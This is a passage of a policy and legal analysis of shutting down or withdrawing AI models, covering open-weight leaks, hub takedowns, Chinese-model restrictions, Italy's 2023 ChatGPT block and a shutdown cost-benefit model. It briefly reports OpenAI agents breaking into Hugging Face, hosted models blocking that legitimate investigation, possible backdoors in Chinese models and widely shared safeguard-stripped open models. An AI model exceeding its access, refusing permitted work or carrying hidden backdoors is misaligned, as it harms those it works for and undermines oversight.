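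By then other people were improving the leaked models. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop, and three days later Stanford researchers announced a modified version they had trained for less than $600. That July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

A Microsoft team released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later, saying it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the models put them back on Hugging Face almost immediately, and commercial hosts offered the largest one through OpenRouter. That model's Apache licence allowed both the re-uploading and the commercial hosting.

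In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, which could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four realistic voices. Microsoft disabled the project's GitHub page on 5 September, saying that people had used the tool in ways the company hadn't intended. Volunteers maintained a copy of the code on GitHub, and within days the largest version was available on Hugging Face from another account. Microsoft later reopened its page without the speech-generating code.

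In all four cases copies reappeared within about a week, and in three of them people could find copies on the original hub or the biggest one. But this is weak evidence about what a court order would do. Microsoft's licences allowed the new uploads, so Hugging Face had no legal reason to delete them. Meta did object, and the hub acted on the copies Meta named but not on all the others. An order that required a hub to look for new copies of Tern, and fined it for leaving them up, would probably reduce the number of copies there considerably. No one has tried such an order, and it would not remove the torrents.

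### Does clearing the hubs help?

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once its weights are public. But it also states that if hubs remove a model, some people will struggle to find it, and describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. The report cites one source for the second point and does not measure how many people give up.

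Evidence from other services suggests they are right about casual users. The attack-for-hire sites that police seized in December 2022 lost most of their visitors even if they reopened, but the number of attacks recovered because customers found other sites or methods. Someone who can't find Tern can download a different open model, so removing Tern from the hubs reduces harm only if Tern can do something that other open models can't.

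Hubs may matter most because they connect skilled and unskilled users. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it and upload the result for anyone to run. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models have had their safeguards deliberately disabled in this way, and that modified open image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. An order to delete these modified models would burden lawful users much less than an order to delete the originals, although some safety researchers study the modified versions.

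How much it helps to remove weights from the hubs therefore depends on the harm. Many people make fake nudes, and each does some damage, so stopping half of them would spare many victims. A biological attack needs only one capable group, and such a group will find a torrent or already have a copy. The only order likely to prevent that kind of harm is one issued before the developer publishes the weights.

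### Why size matters

To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in a computer's fast memory. The memory it needs is roughly:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. Developers often publish them at 16 bits each, and users commonly compress them to 4 bits, which loses some quality but cuts the memory to a quarter. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs 4 GB (8 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte). Gerganov's software used this compression to run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop.

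| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | What can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | About 60 GB | One data-centre chip or an expensive workstation |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | About 335 GB | A server or a very well-equipped desktop |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Several servers |

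These are minimum figures, because the computer also needs memory for the conversation itself. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in Shanghai in July 2026, and its parameter count comes from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 GB of fast memory, so K3 would need at least three such servers. Renting three would cost about $43,000 a month at 2025 prices of roughly $2.50 per chip per hour. A well-funded criminal group could afford that, but most individuals could not.

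A court has more power over K3 than over an 8-billion-parameter model because almost everyone who uses K3 depends on a company that runs it, and that company has an address, a bank account and customer records. Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

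This power has limits, though. A host that sells access to K3 by name knows it is running the model and can stop. A cloud company that rents out bare machines usually doesn't look at what its customers do with them, and a customer can encrypt the files. An order to keep K3 off its machines would force the company to start inspecting them, which lawful customers would resent. Hosts in China would also keep serving the model. A US court could order internet providers to block them, but blocking orders have had problems elsewhere.

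Large models are also used to train smaller ones. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published six models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on R1's answers. They were weaker than R1, but the smaller ones ran on a laptop. An order that named only R1 would not have covered them. Extending it to every model trained on R1's output would have made it very hard to enforce, because a model's answers look much like any other text.

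The advantage also shrinks with time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the best models. If that continues, an order against the hosts of a very large model would delay wide access to its abilities by a year or so. The delay could help a lot if defenders used it to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

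### Are the weights themselves an infringing copy?

A claimant could reach many more copies if the law treated the weights as contraband. Getty Images, the picture agency, came close to arguing this in London against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty said that Stability had trained the model on millions of Getty photographs, but it dropped the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Its main copyright claim then rested on the argument that the model was an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into the country.

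British copyright law forbids people to import an article they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy, unless it is for private and domestic use. It also forbids distributing such an article or possessing it in the course of a business. If Getty had won, it could have given notice to hubs, hosts and companies using Stable Diffusion in-house in Britain, then sued those that continued. Only hobbyists at home would have been largely safe. This would put a claimant in a much better position than having to show that each host was working with the developer.

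On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted Getty's argument that an "article" could be an electronic file. But she held that an infringing copy must contain the copied work, or have contained it at some point, and Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's pictures. It made no difference that training the model in Britain might have infringed copyright. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over early versions that sometimes generated images with its watermarks.

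In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing-copy point. Even if her ruling stands, it may not protect every model, because it relied on what Stable Diffusion's weights contained. In the GEMA case, a week after her ruling, the Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. A claimant with that kind of evidence against an open-weight text model could argue in an English court that the weights contain the work. The first half of Smith's ruling would help that claimant, since a downloaded file would count as an article.

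Copyright law would still be an odd way to withdraw a dangerous model, because the claimant would be a publisher or picture agency, which could settle the case in return for a licence fee and leave the model in circulation.

### The US debate over Chinese open weights

The largest current dispute over access to open weights is about whether the United States should bar Chinese models. It has mostly involved ministers, agencies and Congress rather than courts. Officials have considered measures that would affect different copies:

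- **Blacklisting the developers.** The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List in 2025. In June 2026 a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.
- **Making hosts liable.** The White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
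- **Using supply-chain powers.** The Commerce Department drafted rules that would have applied its authority over domestic supply chains to Chinese open models.
- **Warning businesses off.** Two security offices considered a public advisory about Chinese AI companies.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes the last three proposals and the 2025 blacklisting plan, and reports that officials who opposed regulation stopped them all. Interest revived in July 2026, when Kimi K3 proved nearly as good as American models at a lower price.

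The Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company, so it doesn't cover downloading that company's weights. Listing Moonshot might still deter large businesses from using Kimi, because their lawyers would want to avoid a blacklisted firm. Host liability would suit the problem better, particularly for the largest models, but it wouldn't affect a business that ran a smaller model on its own machines. The broadest proposal was an earlier one, Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which could have covered an individual's download of DeepSeek.

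Supporters of restrictions worry about dependence, sabotage and theft. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July that Chinese models might contain backdoors that audits could miss, and that defence contractors were using Cursor to write military software. He asked for a ban on government contractors' use of Chinese models, stricter controls on chip exports to China and support for American open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole American technology by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers.

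Cotton also cited an estimate that nearly 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models. That is hard to reconcile with a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, quoted by the Atlantic Council, in which slightly under half of the founders who replied used open-weight models from any country. The 80% may describe only start-ups that already use open models. Either way, a ban would affect many small companies.

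Opponents say a ban would mainly help the biggest American developers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. Several signatories sell chips or cloud services to users of open models, so they have money at stake too. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to remove their competition.

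JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer and venture investor who wrote the Atlantic Council's article, asks how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He would rather enforce existing laws against fraudulent accounts and the theft of trade secrets. He also points out that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model on its own machines to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because hosted models had blocked the work.

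Other writers take positions in between. A contributor to Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but thinks the developers of open models, like other developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls and suggests that lawmakers focus on the firms that provide access to models. A contributor to Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development could push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

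The security arguments are strongest for government systems, where the US has acted. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, without a court order, told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions. The department published the order in October. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the department's reasons included data going to servers in China and possible malware. The concern about data applies to DeepSeek's own app, but not to its weights on an American server.

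*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the order doesn't affect private computers or personal use, and that agencies will find it hard to track which outside products contain DeepSeek. If the government struggles to find a model inside software it has bought, a private claimant would do worse. *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Beijing Review, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the order an abuse of national security and promised to protect Chinese companies.

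Private companies could still use Chinese open weights freely in late November. The US had not added any Chinese AI developer to its Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), and Anthropic was relying on technical defences to stop others from copying Claude. Two House committee chairmen are investigating Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash over their use of Chinese models. Airbnb says it uses only a few, through American providers that keep its data separate.

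The newest idea, milder than a ban, is to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Treasury and White House officials have discussed it, AsiaOne reports, though it was unclear on 20 November whether it had much support. Its purpose is to embarrass companies into switching. Claimants would also learn which businesses run a particular model in-house, and a court order can't reach those businesses until someone identifies them.

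## What do shutdowns cost, and who pays?

Users bear most of the losses from a shutdown, and they rarely get compensation, even when the order turns out to be wrong. How much they lose depends mainly on whether they can switch to something similar. Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023 did modest damage to programmers' work, but people depended on chatbots far less then. The public loses almost nothing when a nudify site closes. Closing a general chatbot would probably do more harm than good, unless that chatbot posed a danger that its rivals did not.

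### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against OpenAI without going to court. Ten days earlier a fault had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. The authority also objected that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13 (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024)).

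The order required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and it took effect as soon as the company received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses on 31 March. The company risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales if it disobeyed.

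OpenAI offered to cooperate and met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority set nine conditions and promised to suspend the block once OpenAI met the first seven. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data in training, let them object, and correct or delete false information about them. It also had to ask Italian users their age, though children could lie. The other two conditions, a plan for proper age checks and a publicity campaign, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

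### What happened to programmers' work

Two groups of researchers used public records of GitHub activity to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries where ChatGPT still worked.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it began. Italians' overall output did not change significantly, but they closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for changes). On an average day about 1.4% of users closed an issue, and the block cut that by 0.45 percentage points.

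Less experienced programmers, meaning those with newer accounts, were about 10% more likely to record any output during the first two working days without ChatGPT, and then the effect shrank. ChatGPT's code often contained errors in 2023, so these programmers may have been losing time on its mistakes.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of this study, reported that Italian output had fallen by about half. That figure covered only software releases in the first two working days by people who listed an employer. About 2.4% of those people published a release on a given day, and their other activity didn't change significantly. The larger study replaced this version, so the 50% figure is no longer a reliable estimate.

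Many Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 index. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to the Tor network, was about 9% higher over the week. These workarounds and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that kept working in Italy, probably hid some of the effect of losing ChatGPT.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. They compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all. The block cut coding activity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing projects rose by 9.6%. Access raised coding output most for less experienced developers, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky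 found.

Both results could be right, because a beginner might write more in the first two days without ChatGPT and still get less done over a month. For a court considering an order that lasts for weeks, the longer study is the better guide. But a longer period gives other changes in Italy more time to affect the results, and evidence from a single block in one country can't rule that out.

### Share prices and financial analysts

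In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ranked firms by exposure, meaning how much of their work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and matched Italian firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the block, shares in the most exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than shares in the less exposed. The gap was largest for small and new firms. The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly, and the exposed firms' shares had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned.

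A 9% loss is far too large to be the cost of four weeks without a four-month-old chatbot. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so investors were probably reacting to the risk of more restrictions in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest this as a reason the shares didn't recover. A court can't calculate the cost of a month's shutdown from this figure, but the loss is some evidence that a sudden order can frighten investors in companies it doesn't target.

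The evidence about financial analysts is more convincing. The published version of *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies, so news about a company affected both groups. The analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer forecasts. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened.

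*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports that Bertomeu criticised the regulator for acting without consulting the people affected or weighing costs and benefits. This is a fair criticism of the lack of warning, but the studies measured only the costs. The authority also obtained new rights for people whose data OpenAI had used, including many who had never opened ChatGPT, and share prices and GitHub data don't capture those rights.

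### Why a block would cost more now

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten frequent chatbot users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days. Some postponed or abandoned tasks, and some accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. A DJ found that looking up information about equipment took too long to be worth the time. Participants also felt that the work was more their own, and some found colleagues more helpful than the chatbot. The study is tiny, most participants were students, and all of them volunteered. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, so the study probably understates how hard it is to stop at a bad moment.

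Outages provide a larger sample than court-ordered shutdowns. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected records of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared them with public records of automated cryptocurrency trading. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of normal. It rebounded three days later, so much of this work was only delayed. Programs already released kept running as usual.

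The cost of a shutdown order depends partly on how a company uses the chatbot. A company that used it to write software can keep running that software after a court closes the chatbot, but a product that sends every customer's question to the chatbot stops working at once. The apps that resold Claude Fable 5 would have stopped this way if they had not had another model to fall back on.

Investors also use chatbots to trade. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied outages in 2023. The researchers' university, SMU in Singapore, reports that trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during eight major ones. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar fall of 5.6% in trading by small investors. It isn't clear that anyone loses from this. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with AI's help made share prices more informative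 in the long run, but the title of He's paper refers to herding, in which investors copy one another.

Whether people have a substitute can matter more than how much they use AI. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found that when Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, programmers who had used it mostly moved to an older Claude model and didn't slow down. The effects would be different if an order closed every major chatbot at once, but no country with heavy AI use has tried that.

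### When users are attached to the service

Some users lose something that a rival product can't replace. Replika users talk to an AI companion that they name and customise, and some treat it as a romantic partner. In early February 2023, two months before the ChatGPT order, the Garante told Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. The timing suggests a connection, but the order covered only Italy and didn't require that change.

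Users complained that their companions had become cold or were no longer the same person, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied users' reactions and ran experiments in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Users who felt their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. In a survey, users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products. People who post on a Replika forum or answer a survey about it are probably more attached than the average user, so these results are weak evidence of how common such grief is.

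People also grow attached to general-purpose chatbots. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warm manner, with GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days after protests. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that some people missed a tool that suited their work and others missed a companion. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a preprint about Reddit posts during a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes both kinds of loss.

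Users' attachment to a chatbot can be an argument both for and against shutting it down. Florida accuses OpenAI of making young users dependent on ChatGPT. If that is true, shutting it down overnight would hurt the users the state wants to protect. A judge could reduce the harm by giving users a few weeks' notice, time to save their conversations and information about where to get help. That would work for dependence, but not for an urgent danger such as a chatbot that encourages a user to attack someone.

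### Who pays when an order proves wrong

In US federal courts, a company that a judge has wrongly shut down can normally recover its losses only from the bond or other security that the claimant provided. The Supreme Court said in *W.R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983) that without a bond there is no claim for damages. The judge sets the amount. In the Napster case, the record companies' bond was $5 million, at most a third of 1% of what Napster thought it was worth.

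Federal agencies don't have to provide security. Florida's rules let a judge waive the bond when the state seeks an injunction, so OpenAI might have no way to recover its losses if the temporary injunction Florida wants turned out to be a mistake.

English courts protect defendants better, because a private claimant who wants an interim injunction usually has to promise to pay for any loss the injunction causes, with no fixed limit. The judge should also consider extending the promise to cover outsiders' losses. Public authorities enforcing the law usually don't have to make this promise. In *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the financial regulator did not have to cover losses its freezing order caused to outsiders such as banks.

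None of these rules does much for ordinary users. An American bond protects the parties that the judge restrained, not their customers. A business that lost a week's sales because its chatbot stopped would have to rely on its contract, and software contracts usually limit what the seller owes. OpenAI refunded Italians who had bought a ChatGPT subscription in March 2023, but users of the free version got nothing.

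Italy's dealings with OpenAI also show how slowly a court corrects a regulator. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the conduct behind the 2023 order. A judge in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI, which was challenging it, provided a guarantee for the whole amount.

The court cancelled the fine after a hearing in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma (2026)). OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator recognised in February 2024 as the company's base in the EU. The court held that the case belonged to Ireland from then on. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out, so the ruling doesn't show that the 2023 block was wrong. The ruling came nearly three years after ChatGPT had returned, so even a decision against the block would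 have been too late to help anyone who lost work in April 2023.

Some losses cannot be compensated because the data is gone, as happened to Megaupload's lawful users. Chatbot users could lose years of conversations, and business customers could lose model versions they had paid to adapt, which exist only on the developer's machines. As with Megaupload's files, giving users a month to download their data would prevent much of the loss, and a judge who freezes the company's money should set some aside to pay for storing it.

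### What the shutdown calculators measure

NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet disruptions, offers an online calculator called the Cost of Shutdown Tool. A user picks a country, a service and a length of time and gets a figure in dollars within seconds, which is why news reports about shutdowns often quote it. The tool builds on methods from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and CIPESA, an African digital-policy group. In simplified form, these methods work as follows:

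cost = yearly national output × share that depends on the service × days blocked ÷ 365

Italy's output in 2023 was about €2.1 trillion. If 0.1% of it depended on ChatGPT, the 28-day block cost about €160 million, and if 0.01% did, it cost about €16 million. Nobody has measured that share, so both estimates are guesses.

The formula also treats every day alike, although Italians took up workarounds within days. It counts a purchase postponed by a week as a loss and doesn't account for people who switch to another service. These faults make the estimate too high, but relying on national output also lowers it by leaving out things people value but don't pay for, such as messages to relatives, free tutoring or the companionship that Replika's users missed.

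The Internet Society's newer calculator, NetLoss, uses statistical estimates of how past shutdowns affected output, jobs and foreign investment. This approach is better for estimating the cost of cutting off a whole country, but it is of little use for a single chatbot. Neither calculator counts the harm a shutdown prevents, so a government official can always reply that the figure is one-sided.

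### A worked comparison

A judge needs both sides of the sum, and can start from this:

net benefit = harm × (1 − share displaced) − lawful use × (1 − share recovered) − enforcement

The share displaced is the part of the harm that continues on other services. The share recovered is the part of the lawful value that users get back by switching.

Suppose a nudify site makes 50,000 fake nudes of real people a month, and the harm averages $100 per image, since some victims never find out and others suffer badly. Both figures are assumptions. The total harm would be $60 million a year. The estimate of how many users would switch to another site after a shutdown is based on darknet markets, where 85% of regular users moved to another market within five days of a closure.

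We assume the general chatbot has 10 million users in the country who each get $20 of value from it a month, for a total of $200 million a month. We also assume that scams, dangerous advice and other misuse do $20 million of harm a month.

| | Nudify site closed for a year | General chatbot closed for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done through the service | $60 million (assumed) | $20 million (assumed) |
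| Share displaced | 85% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) |
| **Harm prevented** | **$9 million** | **$4 million** |
| Value of lawful use | $0.1 million (assumed) | $200 million (assumed) |
| Share recovered | 0% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) |
| **Lawful use lost** | **$0.1 million** | **$40 million** |
| **Cost of enforcement** | **$0.1 million (assumed)** | **$1 million (assumed)** |
| **Net benefit** | **$8.8 million** | **−$37 million** |

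Closing the nudify site is worthwhile even though most of its customers go elsewhere. The site has so little lawful use that displacement would have to exceed 99.6% before the order did more harm than good. Assuming an average harm of $10 per image instead of $100, the net benefit would still be about $0.7 million. The losses also fall on the right people, since the site's customers lose a way of harming others and the women in the photographs benefit.

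The chatbot result doesn't depend much on displacement either. If lawful and harmful users switch to other services at the same rate, switching reduces the harm prevented and the benefit lost by the same proportion, so the order can be worthwhile only if the chatbot does more harm than good. With 80% switching, the harm would have to be about $205 million a month to justify the order, ten times the assumed figure. If the court closed every chatbot and nobody could switch, the net loss would grow to $181 million.

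An order against one function does better than shutting down the whole chatbot. Suppose the function causes half the chatbot's harm and accounts for 1% of its lawful use, and that the rate of switching and the cost of enforcement stay the same. The order prevents $2 million of harm and costs users $0.4 million, leaving a net benefit of $0.6 million after enforcement costs. A more expensive court fight would wipe out this small gain.

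The result for the whole chatbot changes if the model can do something dangerous that no other model can. Suppose it adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, and that only 10% of this risk would move to other models if the chatbot closed. The expected harm is then $1 billion a month, and closing the chatbot prevents $900 million of it at a cost of about $41 million. If other models could help the attacker just as well, closing it would prevent almost none of that harm, and lawful users would still bear the loss. A court asked to close a general chatbot over such a danger should therefore first find out what the next-best model can do. Anthropic made that comparison for Fable only after the government had shut it down.
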